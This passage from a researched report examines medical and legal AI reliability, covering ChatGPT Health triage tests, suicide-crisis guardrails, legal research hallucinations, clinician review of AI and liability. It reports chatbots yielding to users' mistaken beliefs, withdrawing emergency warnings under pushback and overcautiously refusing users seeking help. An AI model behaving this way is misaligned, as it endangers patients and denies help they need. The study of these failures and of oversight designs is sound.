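|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

Most people who should have stayed at home were advised to see a doctor, but none were advised to go to the emergency department. The more serious errors were in emergencies, where 33 responses (52%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

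That figure rests on four vignettes about two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In some answers, the product noted that the patient's carbon dioxide level was an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it, for example because he could still speak in full sentences. Based on the study's figures, the other five errors all appear to come from the ketoacidosis vignette that included blood tests. When the ketoacidosis patient described only his symptoms, the product sent him to the emergency department every time. It also never rated the urgency too low in 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction.

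The social-pressure conditions used remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", although some remarks were falsely alarming. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency shifted in 13.3% of responses with a remark, compared with 3.3% without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues also express this as an odds ratio of 11.7, which makes the change sound larger. Of the 40 shifts with or without a remark, 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

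The remarks had no significant effect in the clear cases, which include all the emergencies behind the 52% figure. Social pressure therefore doesn't explain most of the missed emergencies, and a product with no sycophancy might still have missed them. The pressure was mild, though, since the patient reported another person's view once and never argued. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect either, but the test was too small to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

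The researchers also examined a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US helpline. They wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again in two versions each, and tested them under 16 conditions. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes. These were one of the six in which the patient had a method in mind and three of the eight in which the patient did not. Fourteen vignettes are too few to establish that the banner works worse at higher risk, but one pair shows a clear fault. A 27-year-old patient said he was thinking about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal blood test results, which don't make him any safer.

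This guardrail failed all 16 times on the same vignette, and it might fail for every user who sends a similar message. A tired nurse, by contrast, might overlook a warning sign in one patient and notice it in the next. But a company that learns of a fault in its guardrail can correct it for everyone at once.

### How much depended on the form of the answer

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time.

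*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this objection. The original test made the product pick a letter from A to D, rely only on the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one standard version of each of the 60 vignettes, changing the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

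| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Rated too low, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, under the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The free-text answers to the rewritten emergencies look worst, but all of those counted as not urgent enough still recommended same-day care. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models told the patient to check his glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check them. Two AI judges had to reduce this advice to a single letter, and they often chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 vignettes, 60%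 of the free-text answers to the rewritten cases depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. Conditional advice makes sense in a conversation, but it can't earn credit in a test that ends after one reply.

A physician who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. If that physician is right and the three who set the original standard are wrong, most of the 33 errors should not have been counted.

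The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails real patients. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't rule out a problem with the product itself, because it was not available where they work. Their results also don't explain why normal blood tests made the crisis banner disappear, although a classifier may respond differently to an exam-style message than to one from a real user.

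Tests of later models are more encouraging. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in four of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions, compared with eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an evaluation in which physicians judged 3,500 responses. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, missed warning signs or necessary referrals less often than other physicians who wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access.

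OpenAI also says that the share of health responses its own monitoring software flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It doesn't give the starting rate, so outsiders can't tell how many problems remain. An answer can also be factually correct and still agree too readily with the user. When the company opened its health feature to US adults in July, it said physicians had tested the feature extensively but didn't publish how often it missed emergencies.

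### What the app adds to the model

Some guardrails are built into the model and others into the app around it. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They asked five models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times through each public app and 100 times through the application programming interface (API), the direct connection developers use to build their own products.

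The apps directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous 4.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the API. For the next most dangerous group, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. So the apps' extra layers seem to block a good deal of harmful information, though not in every case. Gemini's app answered slightly more questions overall than its API, and ChatGPT's app answered one of the most dangerous questions 25 times out of 100, while its API answered it once.

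The extra caution also made it harder to get help. When a user reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok's app never gave a direct answer in 100 attempts, although the same model did so every time through the API. An indirect reply could still point to a helpline. But a guardrail that reacts to the topic of suicide can treat a request for help much like a request for a method.

Developers who build on the API have to add their own protections, and many seem to do it badly. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* gives commercial AI mental health apps an average of 24.9 points out of 65 for crisis support, and none was rated "good".

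A guardrail can also alert a person. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) studied 650 adults, most or all with at least mild symptoms, who used Sona, a mental health chatbot that sent risk alerts to clinicians. The clinicians began trying to contact people after an average of 11.5 minutes, but reached only 73 of the 172 who had triggered an alert.

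Only 50 of the 284 alerts came from software that read the conversations. The others came from a fixed questionnaire about thoughts of death or self-harm, which doesn't depend on how the chatbot interprets what someone says. A health product could do the same for chest pain by asking every user who reports it about breathlessness and arm pain, whatever they believe the cause is. This would not stop the model from agreeing that the pain is heartburn, but it would give a separate rule enough information to override the model.

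### Long conversations

OpenAI has defended ChatGPT Health by saying that it does better when it can ask questions, but the company has also said that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Both claims may be true, since two or three questions can fill in missing facts, while a long exchange gives the user more chances to pressure the model. Joy and Farhan's scripted dialogues showed how far models can give in to that pressure within five turns.

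The tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues, Weilnhammer and colleagues and Cantor and colleagues all used single messages, so they could not detect this. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users talked over several turns with health chatbots designed for South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but then backed down from their warnings. A test of the first reply alone would have counted these conversations as successes, and a measure of user satisfaction might have scored the chatbots higher for backing down. The developers corrected the faults before releasing the revised safeguards or expanding the services.

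The SIM-UT results matter for sycophancy because a referral doesn't protect the user if the chatbot withdraws it when they object. A product could prevent this by allowing some warnings to be canceled only by new medical facts, not by the user's reluctance, but it would still need a way to tell the two apart.

A filter that examines each message separately can miss a false belief that builds up over 50 messages that each look harmless. The classifier in the Sona study read the whole conversation, but only after it had ended. Running it after every message would catch problems sooner but would cost more. OpenAI's published figures on its later health improvements don't include a separate result for long conversations, so they don't show how much of this weakness remains.

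### Legal research tools tied to sources

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers rely heavily on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a database for documents that match the question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then answer from the text of a court decision instead of from what it retained in training.

In the best-known test of these tools, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three of them between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or the facts, or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on articles by its publisher's own lawyers, gave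 incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

Retrieval helps more to prevent invented cases than to keep the model from misstating real ones. The Westlaw tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. A search can also retrieve a decision from the wrong state or period because the wording is similar. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, which gives a lawyer more statements to check.

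The tools did better on the 22 questions that contained a mistaken premise than on any other type, which is encouraging evidence about sycophancy. But they did not always correct the user. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a false premise about Justice Ginsburg's position on same-sex marriage and added more false information about the case. Retrieval also can't correct a one-sided request. If a lawyer asks for decisions that support her argument, even a perfect search engine will return only those, and the model will have no opposing decisions to mention.

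These figures are now old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that they do not cover LexisNexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. UNC Law Library was still quoting the 17% to 33% range in June 2026, together with the *Farris* case, which shows that CoCounsel can produce errors but not how often. The newer products may well be more accurate, but a lawyer can't infer by how much from a test of their predecessors.

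### Disclaimers

LexisNexis once advertised its citations as free of hallucinations. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a US case in which the company's assurance of accuracy was cited in a filing to defend the use of Lexis+ AI. The lawyer was still liable for a $3,500 fine. LexisNexis has since claimed only to reduce or minimise hallucinations.

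Makers of general chatbots usually promise less. OpenAI said that ChatGPT Health was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but it also promoted the product as a way to learn how urgently to see a clinician. It is hard to judge urgency without some idea of what is wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such products work as triage services in practice, regardless of their disclaimers.

A fixed disclaimer appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help the user tell them apart. It might make people more careful in general, but related experiments give little reason to expect a large effect. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, flattery still swayed participants who believed the advice came from an AI. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants knew that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong but still did not outperform it. Neither experiment tested a disclaimer in a real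 product.

A warning specific to the answer should be more useful. If the chatbot tells the woman that heartburn is likely, it could add that sweating, breathlessness or pain spreading to her arm would mean she needs emergency care. She could check for these herself. OpenAI's general advice to discuss medical decisions with a healthcare provider is sound, but she can follow it only if she can reach one.

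### Laws on chatbot safeguards

Some US states have stopped leaving these choices to companies. Axios reports that states have passed laws banning AI apps and services from making therapeutic decisions or offering mental health care, and Glasner and colleagues cite California as a state with emerging rules on how chatbots respond to a crisis. Courts may also intervene. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs asked a California court in July to halt the health feature until independent auditors could verify that it was safe, and OpenAI launched the feature the next day.

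A ban on a subject is relatively easy to enforce, because an inspector can test a therapy app by asking it for therapy. But it also removes useful advice, and people can describe the same problem to a general chatbot as a quarrel with a partner or trouble at work. A duty to show crisis information would help some people who mention suicide, but unless the software recognises what he means, it would not help a man who never mentions suicide but says his family would be better off without him, and whose chatbot keeps agreeing.

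Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluations before release, as medical devices do. To include sycophancy in these evaluations, regulators could require a company to test its chatbot on the same emergencies with and without a user's mistaken explanation, over several turns. The company would then have to publish how many more emergencies the chatbot misses when the user is wrong.

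## When does a professional reviewer lower the risk?

Review works best when the reviewer can compare the AI's output with a record or with her own memory. A doctor who dictates a note knows what she said, so she can spot transcription errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of automated note-taking, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these figures are shares of notes, reviewers fixed about 88% of the faulty ones, close to the 90% catch rate in the optimistic calculation.

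Some of these errors are obvious, as when one program turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into at least ten minutes. Newer products go beyond transcription and use a language model to condense the whole consultation into a note, which can leave things out. O'Kane and colleagues report invented material in 1.47% of the sentences in such notes, and omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. About 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

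As with a one-sided case for pneumonia, omissions are harder to find than invented details. But a doctor may notice that her note leaves out a symptom the patient has just described, though she is less likely to notice that it leaves out a diagnosis she never considered.

### Staff who watch the conversation

A reviewer can also monitor a patient's conversation with a chatbot. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two services that work this way. Therabot, a mental health chatbot, combines automatic monitoring with human staff, and clinicians can take over a conversation within minutes. Mo, a medical chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, assigns every conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or step in.

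This arrangement is unusually well suited to catching sycophancy. The chatbot is agreeing with the patient, so the reviewer has no opinion of her own to defend. She can also read the whole exchange and see the chatbot gradually give in to the patient.

Vedadi and colleagues point out that the difficulty is finding enough staff. If clinicians spent one minute on each of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users, the work would take five million hours a week, or about 125,000 people working full time.

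### A chatbot that withholds its diagnosis

Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tried to save doctors' time by letting them review conversations later. Their chatbot, g-AMIE, interviews a patient but gives no individual diagnosis or treatment advice. It then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. A separate component screens each reply before the patient sees it, because worried patients may press for a diagnosis and a helpful model may give one.

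Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, they played the same scenarios with early-career physicians and with nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who all had to withhold advice in the same way. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had conducted the interview.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
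|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The arrangement prevented unapproved advice from reaching patients fairly well. Evaluators found no reply in which g-AMIE had definitely given individual advice, although they had some doubt about 10% of the interviews. Reviewing a case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

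The review did little to improve the diagnoses. Independent physicians judged that the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in four cases and made it worse in 13. This may partly reflect taste, since the reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes and the independent physicians may have wanted the detail. But the reviewers did consistently correct g-AMIE's made-up details, which they could check against the transcript.

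Vedadi and colleagues suggest that g-AMIE's design also left less opportunity for sycophancy, because the reviewing physician received a fixed note and could not argue with the chatbot. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that the format prevented useful discussion.

### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reverses the roles by having software review clinicians' work. Its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see the patients and make the decisions. The software, AI Consult, reads their notes as they work and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but have to open and acknowledge a red one before continuing.

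*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The study's figures imply that these clinicians still made a diagnostic error in about 29% of visits, compared with about 35% without it. Preventing roughly one diagnostic error in six is valuable in a busy clinic, but it is far below a 90% reduction. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model runs the tool.

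*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that measured outcomes for 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with AI Consult recorded appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often.

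An expert panel in the trial also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and only 4% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified, and at least 634 of those concerned advice it had rated as safe. The clinicians therefore probably erred mainly by disregarding good advice rather than by following bad advice.

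AI Consult reads the clinician's diagnosis before judging it, so a sycophantic version would show green when it should show red. Examining the red alerts cannot reveal this error. Penda reduces the risk by instructing the model to look for problems, which is better than asking whether it agrees, and by giving it examples of each colour.

### Six conditions to test

In these arrangements, the checker usually has a record to work from, a narrower task than the person or program being checked, and a chance to intervene early. These arrangements and the failures described earlier suggest six conditions for useful review, and none of the studies met all six.

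| Condition | How a hospital could test it |
|---|---|
| Checking costs less than redoing the work | Time both on the same cases |
| The reviewer has enough time for each case | Measure the catch rate at the normal daily workload |
| The reviewer records her own view first, and the model doesn't see it | Inspect the time stamps and the text sent to the model |
| A third person settles disagreements | Count how often each side turns out to be right |
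| Planted errors measure the catch rate | Count how many the reviewer finds |
| The reviewer can stop an output without penalty | See whether those who stop more drafts lose pay, miss targets or attract complaints |

A lawyer can look up a case much faster than she can research the whole question. But to check whether a patient really has pneumonia, a doctor largely has to make the diagnosis again. Sycophantic errors therefore tend to take too much work to check, unless a test such as a scan can settle the matter. O'Kane and colleagues report that even editing a draft note took clinicians in simulations an average of 4.5 minutes. Reviewers of g-AMIE needed about 60% of the time of a full consultation, so a clinic that gives reviewers two minutes per case can't rely on Google's results.

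**Recording a view first.** The evidence for having doctors record their own view before seeing the AI's is mixed. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarises an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgement first. Recording a view first may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat in ordinary cases. It is still worth doing where the model might echo the doctor, and a hospital needs the doctor's separate answer to run the audit of shared errors that Amoei and colleagues propose.

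In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a care plan, read a model's feedback and revise the plan if they wished. Physicians at the clinics then assessed the assisted and unassisted plans without knowing which was which. This comparison shows how to measure what the AI adds once someone has committed to a view. A hospital could also have the model give its opinion without seeing the first plan, to find out how much the model's agreement depends on seeing it.

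Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India that sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on the answer. A third person who reviews disagreements between a doctor and a model should also see a random sample of the cases in which the two agreed, to catch errors they share.

Researchers already plant errors in experiments, and a hospital could do the same in its own queue, provided someone removes any the reviewer misses before they reach a patient. The hospital would need to plant a fair number to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she catches 18 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. If she catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%. Some of the errors should also endorse a wrong view the reviewer has already recorded, or the hospital will learn little about sycophancy from the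 test. Planting errors makes them more common, which may keep reviewers alert, so the result may not apply to a hospital that stops doing it.

A reviewer needs to be free to stop an output, and official penalties are not the only limit on that freedom. Penda's developers first planned to run the check when a patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and some clinicians were uncomfortable taking them back, so Penda moved the check earlier, to when the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Physicians reviewing g-AMIE's cases told the researchers that they wanted more ways to contact the patient or escalate care.

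### When a reviewer makes the result worse

In August 2026, *JAMA* published an essay arguing that doctors who check AI may soon do more harm than good. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* gives the essay's central claim that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports the essay's prediction that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

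The argument is sound as far as the arithmetic goes. A reviewer can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but she can also do the opposite. She reduces the number of errors only if:

model's error rate × her catch rate > model's accuracy × her rate of mistaken overrides

Suppose a reviewer catches and corrects half of a model's errors. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, she helps as long as she wrongly overrules fewer than 5.6% of its right answers. If the model is wrong in only 2%, that limit falls to about 1%. A reviewer whose skill hasn't changed can therefore become harmful because the model has improved.

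However, the formula weights all errors equally. A reviewer who orders ten unnecessary scans and catches one missed clot has increased the number of errors but may well have saved a life.

The essay's main statistical support is a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining humans and AI improved the results when the humans were better than the AI, but adding a human made the results worse when the AI was better. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that human-AI teams did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, but in 85% of the studies they did better than humans alone, by an average of 0.64. A doctor using an AI therefore usually does better than a doctor alone, even if the AI would have done better without her.

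Some medical evidence supports the same conclusion. The physicians who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses made more of them worse than better, and Penda's clinicians ignored a lot of good advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors working with an AI did no better than the AI alone. The essay attributes such results partly to experts' distrust of algorithms and partly to the loss of skill that may follow long use of AI.

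But most of these experiments tested ordinary pairings of a person and a machine, not review designed to meet the six conditions. They give good reason to doubt that adding a doctor automatically makes AI safer, though they don't rule out a benefit from a reviewer who intervenes only when she has information the model lacks, such as the result of a physical examination.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, looked for studies of clinicians working with chatbots and similar models, but found only ten eligible ones up to June 2025. Together, the two that measured diagnostic accuracy suggested that clinicians with AI were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians alone, but the plausible range ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so AI could have made them much less accurate or much more. In two others, AI raised combined scores for diagnosis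 and management by an average of 4.9 percentage points, but the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

In studies that also tested AI alone, professionals working with AI did not always do better than AI alone, but ten small studies can't show that AI alone is generally better. Wang and colleagues also found that AI improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%, a strong reason to keep checking those documents.

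In reply to the essay, John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and asked whether people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many would not, but their preference doesn't show which option is safer.

Ranji makes a better objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Most of the essay's evidence concerns steps in care, such as gathering information and naming the diagnosis, and hospitals have learned that improving these steps doesn't always improve patients' health. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the recorded diagnoses and plans but not the rate of treatment failure. A defender of the essay could answer that the clinicians fully followed only a fifth of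 the red alerts. The trial had no group treated by AI alone, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

### Nobody argued with the AI

The scores for AI alone also mostly leave out sycophancy. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that most comparisons of doctors and AI use simulated vignettes and structured case narratives. The model receives the facts and gives an answer, without a patient insisting that the pain is only heartburn or a doctor mentioning that she suspects pneumonia.

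This applies to much of the essay's evidence. In one study it cites, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for physicians who reviewed most of the same cases. Another study used 56 difficult cases, and the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The earlier version of AMIE did talk to actors, in 159 simulated consultations. In the later g-AMIE study, the actors had instructions to raise concerns and ask about their diagnosis, and g-AMIE declined to speculate when one asked about cancer. But asking whether it might be cancer puts much less pressure on the system than repeatedly insisting on a wrong explanation.

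Sycophancy would probably reduce the AI's advantage but might not remove it. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases when nobody argues with it. If 20% of patients insist on a plausible mistake and the model adopts it in 15% of those conversations, its error rate rises to about 12.7%. The 15% figure is close to GPT-5.6 Luna's rate in Manoranjan and colleagues' tests. A doctor who is wrong in 20% of cases would still do worse, and patients can talk doctors into mistakes too.

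Because of sycophancy, a doctor who tells the model what she suspects may spoil an answer that would otherwise have been right. This gives the essay an argument for removing the doctor. An autonomous system would avoid the doctor's influence, but not the patient's. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to study patients who hold mistaken beliefs and count the errors left uncorrected by AI alone, doctors alone and both together.

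### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to move from full review to largely autonomous AI in one narrow task, renewing prescriptions. In January 2026, the state agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic handle renewal requests. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot covers 191 common drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

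In the plan's first phase, a physician reviews every request. The company then checks 10% of cases in the second phase and randomly selected cases in the third. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every request, but that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

Doctronic's own physicians supplied the results for the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, their percentages work out roughly as follows:

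| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician found it appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| AI passed the request to a physician, who agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
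| AI passed the request to a physician, who thought this overly cautious | 87 |

This appears to give the *JAMA* essay some support, because when the first physician questioned a renewal, the second sided with the AI about two thirds of the time. But asking for more information unnecessarily is a minor mistake compared with renewing a drug that has become dangerous. If even a few of the other 22 renewals would have caused harm, the 43 unnecessary queries could be worthwhile.

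The second physician apparently saw only the cases that the first had questioned. If the first physician approved a renewal without examining it properly, nobody else would have noticed. The 91% agreement rate could therefore reflect a reliable AI, inattentive reviewers or both. Planting errors for the reviewers to catch would help distinguish these explanations. The state's AI office has begun an independent review.

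The results also don't show how the AI performs alone. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents, but a licensed practitioner had authorised every renewal up to then. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits.

Unlike the written cases, the pilot involves real people who want a particular answer. The AI declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases, so it does not agree to every request. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the AI referred requests for reasons such as complications or the need for new laboratory tests. Such rules offer some protection from sycophancy, because insisting on a renewal doesn't change when a patient last had a blood test. Outside testers found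 possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system, although the state office considered harm to typical users unlikely.

Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests where physicians found it too cautious. This is reasonable, since needless referrals delay treatment. But if the company learns mainly from complaints about caution, while careless approvals go unnoticed, each adjustment will make the system more likely to approve requests.

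In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the agreement only after the state made it, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board and continued the pilot. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three more companies with pilots (Legion, Nolla and August AI) and two health systems that have signed on (Intermountain and University of Utah Health).

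Once doctors check only 10% of renewals, their review can still help the company see whether errors are becoming more common, but it can no longer protect the patients whose renewals nobody reads. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 renewals, ten would be dangerous, and a random 10% sample would contain one of them on average and none about 35% of the time.

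## When does a human in the loop only move the blame?

A reviewer who misses most errors can still be useful to the organisation that employs her, because it can hold her responsible for them. This is fair if she had a real chance to prevent the harm. Otherwise, her approval changes who is blamed for an error without making the error less likely.

### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame shifts to humans in complex automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology.

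One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and more water drained away. The backup supply failed too, because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that it was closed. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator. They thought there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

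Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had told staff to take shortcuts when testing valves. The designers had also built a control room that hid the state of the plant.

The idea doesn't fit everyone who gets into trouble for trusting a machine. The local lawyer in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, who signed motions he had apparently never received, could have asked for a copy and looked up nine cases. He had the power to prevent the error, so he deserved his fine. A physician who approves drafted messages between appointments is a harder case, because the clinic decides how many drafts she gets and how long she has to review them. A fair test is whether a careful person with the same information, time and authority would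 usually have caught the error.

Rules that require a human check can also help a bad system get adopted. Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 such policies. He finds that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse. The policies still give a false sense of security. An agency that would hesitate to buy an unreliable algorithm may accept it if an official makes the final decision, and that official then takes the blame instead of the agency and the vendor.

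In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case that Green discusses, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider risk scores from a company's secret formula when sentencing, provided that they received written warnings about the scores' limits and did not treat the scores as decisive. The court did not require evidence that judges who read the warnings can give the scores the right weight.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. An agency that defends a tool by saying that a person checks it is making a factual claim about that person. It seems reasonable to ask for evidence of that claim, even if doing so would delay useful tools and officials working without algorithms never had to pass such a test.

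### Why the clinician is the easiest person to sue

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They argue that a clinician may draw legal liability away from everyone else involved in an AI system, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. In its guidance, the National Health Service in England requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it.

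A patient in England or Wales whom an AI-assisted decision has harmed could in theory sue the developer, but the law makes this unattractive:

- The patient would have to identify and prove a defect in the product, which is slow and expensive when nobody can fully explain how the software reached its answer.
- The main statute dates from 1987, and software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product under it.
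- The producer can argue that the state of knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. Her employer normally pays, so the patient can expect to collect, but the claim still succeeds only if she is found at fault. She or the hospital could then try to recover part of the cost from the developer, but that is difficult for the same reasons, and the developer's contract may exclude it.

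The EU has adopted a product liability directive that covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawton and colleagues argue that the UK may need a similar reform.

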